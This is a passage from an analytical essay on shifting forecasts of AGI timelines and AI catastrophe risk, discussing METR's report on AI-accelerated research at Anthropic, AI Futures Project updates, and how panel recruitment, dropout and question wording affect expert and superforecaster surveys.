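The August dates were only slightly earlier than April's. The authors also decided that their forecasts would from then on assume that development went as fast as was technically possible, which some of them had already been assuming. For anyone who had allowed for government restrictions, this change would bring the dates forward even without new evidence about AI.

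### METR's report on Anthropic

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its November report estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined score from many tests, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Futures Project's response. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

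This surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even the version of its model made by Kokotajlo, who expected AI progress soonest, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February AI's effect on research had been further behind the scenario than any of its other predictions. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

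They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These included extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgement, employees' reports of how much AI helped them, and Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI was automating. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them relied on METR's study of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data.

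The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI accounted for the same 80% of the acceleration, it would make progress about 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public report left out the supporting evidence. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either one may be wrong. The authors mostly blamed the model, and admitted they had published quickly and might have made errors.

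Other forecasters revised their dates in the same month. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for large-scale risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton's (2026) article about AI speeding up AI research. Sentinel shares a founder with Samotsvety, but comparing the two groups' forecasts doesn't show a change over time, because they asked different questions. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz's (2026) round-up of reactions to METR's study. When several forecasters revise their dates because of the same report, their new dates should count as weaker evidence than the same number of separate discoveries would.

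### The same reversal among other forecasters

Other forecasters also moved their dates later and then earlier, as the AI Futures Project did. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who gave at least two dated forecasts of AGI, defined roughly as AI that does most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, as did the combined forecast on Metaculus, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

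This comparison follows the same people over time, so new participants can't explain most of the pattern. But it leaves out anyone who forecast only once, and people may be more likely to publish a new date when they have changed their minds. Definitions also vary, sometimes between two forecasts by the same person. The pattern of reversals is more reliable than the size of any one change.

A larger survey suggests that expecting AGI soon did not make people better at predicting the next year. In a public contest, more than 400 people forecast AI's progress during 2025, and their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected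 it later. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 and overestimated progress on RE-Bench. Most participants had chosen to enter and followed AI closely, which may be why they did better on benchmarks than many of the forecasters Todd scored.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Some forecasters and researchers still expect AGI much later, or did when last surveyed. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language technology, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve every important problem in their field. Those who doubt that scaling is enough think progress to AGI needs new ideas, and that a steep rise in test scores is little help in predicting when those ideas will come. But 57% of the researchers surveyed thought that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, so many of them doubted that scaling was enough while still thinking it helped.

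Forecasters with early dates take some of the same doubts seriously. Kokotajlo thought it especially plausible that current AI is limited because it learns little from experience after training and needs far more data than people do. Lifland expected a shortage of good training data to delay automated coding, and added time for unnoticed mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's authors, suggested in August that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Companies could then have an excellent AI programmer that they did not trust to work alone. For Halstead, the model produced a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030, which Halstead reduced to 60%.

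These arguments are harder to test than a forecast of a benchmark score. A missing ability might hold AI back for decades or a few months, and the trend so far would look the same either way. That is one reason Lifland's date could move by more than 20 years within five years, and why someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept every measurement in METR's report. The report is much harder to reconcile with the view that AI contributes little to AI research, unless METR greatly overestimated AI's share of the acceleration.

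### New dates without new risk estimates

The AI Futures Project's November update called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown because its authors think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. It gave probabilities for when such an AI would arrive, but its main forecasts did not include a new probability of catastrophe.

Expecting AI to arrive earlier need not raise a long-range risk estimate by much. In 2022 Lifland gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a 35% chance of an AI takeover by then. If a takeover requires transformative AI, these figures imply a 44% chance of a takeover once such AI exists. Someone with these views who became certain that transformative AI would arrive this century would raise their takeover estimate only from 35% to 44%, even if their expected arrival date moved decades earlier. They would go higher only if they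 also decided that AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner.

The effect on near-term risk is much larger. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Way Into AI quotes a looser version, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A forecaster could arrive at such a number by becoming more pessimistic about AI, or by deciding that a danger they had expected in the 2030s could come in 2027.

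## How far differences between panels and questions explain the changes

Few of the changes in forecasts since 2022 come from people who answered the same question twice. The participants in the 2023 study did, as did LEAP's matched panelists and the individuals who kept a record of their predicted dates for AGI. But the largest change in forecasts of danger, from 12% among AI experts in 2022 to 5% among LEAP's experts in 2026, comes from comparing two groups that the institute recruited in very different ways.

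### Who counted as an expert

For the 2022 tournament, the organisers contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise, so the expert panel included only people who wanted to spend months forecasting threats to humanity's survival. It had 32 specialists in AI, 15 people who studied long-run threats to humanity in general, and 33 specialists in biological, nuclear or climate risks.

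For LEAP, the institute invited people from lists of prominent figures. According to Murphy and colleagues, about 7% of the people on the full lists completed a survey, ranging from 3.5% of those in industry to 11% of those in policy. LEAP's experts therefore also chose to take part, but they signed up for surveys about AI in general.

In a survey of participants, 44% of the tournament's experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures cover experts in every field, so the shares among the AI specialists may have differed.

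In LEAP, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, but after weighting they counted for only 12% of the panel. The two studies measured ties differently. Attending one meetup was enough to be among the 42%, while LEAP counted anyone who had endorsed the movement, identified with it, received its funding or worked mainly on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Murphy and colleagues chose this wide definition to avoid missing people. LEAP therefore probably had a smaller share of people who were already worried about AI, and weighting reduced their influence further.

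The weighting hardly changed LEAP's results in the first three waves, and computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. This suggests that the panel's makeup has little effect on forecasts of electricity use or test scores. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, which those waves did not cover and on which people who work on existential risk are most likely to differ from their colleagues.

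### Different medians without a change of mind

If everyone in a field put the risk of catastrophe at either 15% or 1% and never changed their mind, the result of a survey of 100 people would depend only on whom the organisers recruited.

| People who say 15% | People who say 1% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 9.4% | 15% |
| 51 | 49 | 8.1% | 15% |
| 49 | 51 | 7.9% | 1% |
| 20 | 80 | 3.8% | 1% |

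Between the first panel and the last, the mean falls by more than half and the median falls to a fifteenth of its earlier value. Replacing two people between the two middle panels causes the whole fall in the median but barely changes the mean. Real opinions are spread more evenly, so medians seldom jump like this, but they can still move a long way if few people hold views near the middle.

A plausible difference in panel membership could be large enough to account for a fall from 12% to 5% on its own. If experts with ties to effective altruism gave an average forecast of 25% and other experts 3%, a panel in which 42% had such ties would average 12.2%, and one in which 12% did would average 5.6%. However, the 25% and 3% are invented, and the published results are medians, which in this example would be 3% both times.

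Chance also matters, because only 30 AI experts answered the 2022 question. If they had been a random sample of a larger group, that group's median would have about a 95% chance of lying between the tenth-lowest and tenth-highest answers. Any answer in the middle third would therefore be a reasonable estimate of the larger group's median.

### People who leave

About half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Superforecasters were used to long forecasting projects, but for most experts it was unusual to spend several months forecasting. Even so, 30 of the 32 AI experts gave a forecast of AI catastrophe, so the median includes nearly everyone the organisers had chosen. Dropout could have affected it mainly by leaving some early forecasts unrevised. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open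 to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. That may be true of the people who signed up, but the median wasn't limited to those who stayed.

Losing participants is a bigger problem for a panel that runs for years. Between LEAP's second and third waves, the number of completed surveys fell by 7.2% among policy specialists, 5.3% among industry staff, 4.7% among computer scientists and 1.7% among economists. If losses continued at different rates, the mix of experts would slowly change. Weighting can correct for that, but not for people leaving because they find AI less interesting or less important than those who stay.

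To see how this biases a comparison, suppose a panel has 50 keen members and 50 indifferent ones. At first the keen members expect AI's impact to reach level 8.2 on the Technological Richter Scale, and the indifferent ones expect 7.4. Over the next year the keen members raise their forecasts by 0.4 and the others don't change theirs. Then 45 keen members and 20 indifferent ones answer the second survey.

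| Comparison | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had left | 7.80 | 8.00 | +0.20 |
| All who answered each survey | 7.80 | 8.23 | +0.43 |
| Only the 65 who answered both | 7.95 | 8.23 | +0.28 |

Comparing the averages of everyone who answered each time gives a change more than twice as large as the real one. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes most of this error, because departures no longer raise the average. Some error remains because keen members, who changed their minds more, are overrepresented among those who answered both times.

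The same reasoning applies to LEAP's repeated question. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasts rose by 0.20 levels among matched experts and 0.39 among matched superforecasters. Suppose again that the matched group had 214 of the original 339 experts and 50 of the original 60 superforecasters. If none of the missing people had changed their minds, the rises for the whole panel would have been about 0.13 and 0.33. To cancel the experts' rise, the missing experts would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 0.34 levels. To cancel the superforecasters' rise, the ten missing superforecasters would have had to lower theirs by an average of almost two levels. Dropout could therefore have exaggerated the rises, but it is unlikely to explain them entirely.

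### Asking for very small probabilities

Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as a percentage, the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events and asked them to answer in odds ("1 in X"). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

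The institute changed two things at once, so the result can't show whether the examples or the odds mattered more. Either could have influenced what people thought was a normal answer. People usually hear percentages used for events like elections, where the chances are seldom below 5%, and odds used for lotteries. Most of these respondents cannot have had a settled belief about extinction for the survey to record, so the similarity between their 5% and the tournament experts' 6% means little.

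The institute ran this test only on the public. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect thousands of times smaller than the public's could matter. If switching to odds cut the superforecasters' forecast of AI extinction from 0.38% to 0.038% and the AI experts' from 3% to 1.5%, the experts' forecast would go from about 8 times the superforecasters' to about 39 times, while the difference would fall from 2.6 percentage points to 1.5.

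In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute had already said in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it planned to find better methods.

If asking for percentages makes everyone's forecasts ten times too high in every survey, the ratio between forecasts from different years is still correct. Comparisons between experts and superforecasters are less reliable, because the two groups may react differently to the same format.

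### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The University of Queensland (2026) reported on a survey in which experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. They thought 18 were each more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce the risk over the next five years. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. LEAP's median expert, asked at about the same time, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

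Much of this difference comes from how the two studies define "catastrophic". In the Queensland study, the term covered more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. In LEAP, a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths. The closest LEAP question is about a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage. The median expert's answers imply about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031, which is much closer to the Queensland figures.

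The Queensland experts may still have been more worried. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories probably overlap, so one event could count under several, and the experts assumed that nobody would take new precautions. Respondents to the two surveys were answering different questions, so their answers aren't directly comparable as "experts' odds of an AI catastrophe".

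### Disagreement within a group

A difference between two medians also hides how much the members of each group disagree. On many LEAP questions, panelists gave a central forecast and a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the result. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. They then divided the total variation into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's means

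The first part measures how unsure individual experts are, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average individual variance is 10², or 100. Each expert's mean is 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance of the means is also 100. Each part therefore makes up half of the total.

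Across LEAP's first three waves, 49% of the spread in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. On the question about work hours in 2030, the median expert said 18%. A quarter of experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. The median expert's own range was about as wide, from 9% to 28%. Disagreement made up a larger share of the spread for 2030 than for 2025.

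This split does not carry over to catastrophe, where panelists gave a single probability. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the same formula attributes nearly all of the variance to uncertainty. In the panel with 60 people at 15% and 40 at 1%, disagreement would account for less than 6% of the variance, even though one group's probability is 15 times the other's.

Groups with clearly different medians can still overlap heavily. The median member of the public expected AI to assist with only 10% of work hours in 2030. Yet across the questions about AI's abilities and effects, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups held the same views.

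### The same questions put to two panels

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), provides the most direct evidence of how much the choice of panel matters. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave their own probabilities that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, which avoids the confusion over LEAP's first wave. They also forecast the US economy with and without assuming rapid progress.

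In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of the survey. The table compares the medians. In both panels, "AI experts" means people from industry and policy.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress, NBER study | Chance of rapid progress, LEAP | Growth in 2050 after rapid progress, NBER study | Growth in 2050 after rapid progress, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
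| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| US public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The median economist in LEAP thought rapid progress twice as likely as the median economist in the other panel did. Some of that difference may come from economists changing their minds over the winter, since LEAP's answers all came between 9 February and 2 March, after many of the others. But the panels also had different members, and LEAP's had been forecasting AI regularly for months. The catastrophe medians from 2022 and 2026 differ by a factor of 2.4, not much more than the difference between these two panels of economists.

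The gap between AI experts and superforecasters also depended on the panel. Assuming rapid AI progress, their forecasts of economic growth in 2050 differed by 1.3 percentage points in the NBER study and 2.6 points in LEAP. The gap almost disappears without any assumption about AI progress. Karger and colleagues report that the median forecast in every group was about 2.5% growth in 2030.

Even the choice of average noticeably changes the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, says that economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. That figure is the mean, which is higher than the median of 10% because a minority of the economists gave much higher figures.

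To see what the experts disagreed about, Karger and colleagues also split the variation in each forecast into a part that came from the chance of rapid progress and a part that came from what would happen at a given level of progress. In an invented example with two forecasters, the difference between scenarios accounted for 89% of the variation. In the experts' real forecasts of growth in 2050, it accounted for less than 5%. Experts' disagreement about growth at a given level of progress accounted for about 26%, and most of the rest was individual uncertainty.

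The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how fast it will arrive. That fits the earlier studies, in which superforecasters and AI experts disagreed most about what advanced AI would do. But the scenarios stop at 2030, and two people who assume rapid progress until then may expect very different progress in the 2030s and 2040s. With this method, the researchers would treat that difference as a disagreement about economic effects.

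AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than superforecasters did. In the NBER study, the middle half of AI experts expected growth in 2050 of between 3.1% and 10% after rapid progress, while the middle half of superforecasters expected between 2.6% and 5%. LEAP's ranges were similar. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement accounted for 62% of the variation among AI experts and 26% among superforecasters. When opinions vary this much, selecting different people can easily change the median. The gap between the groups may therefore depend more on which AI experts take part than on which superforecasters do.
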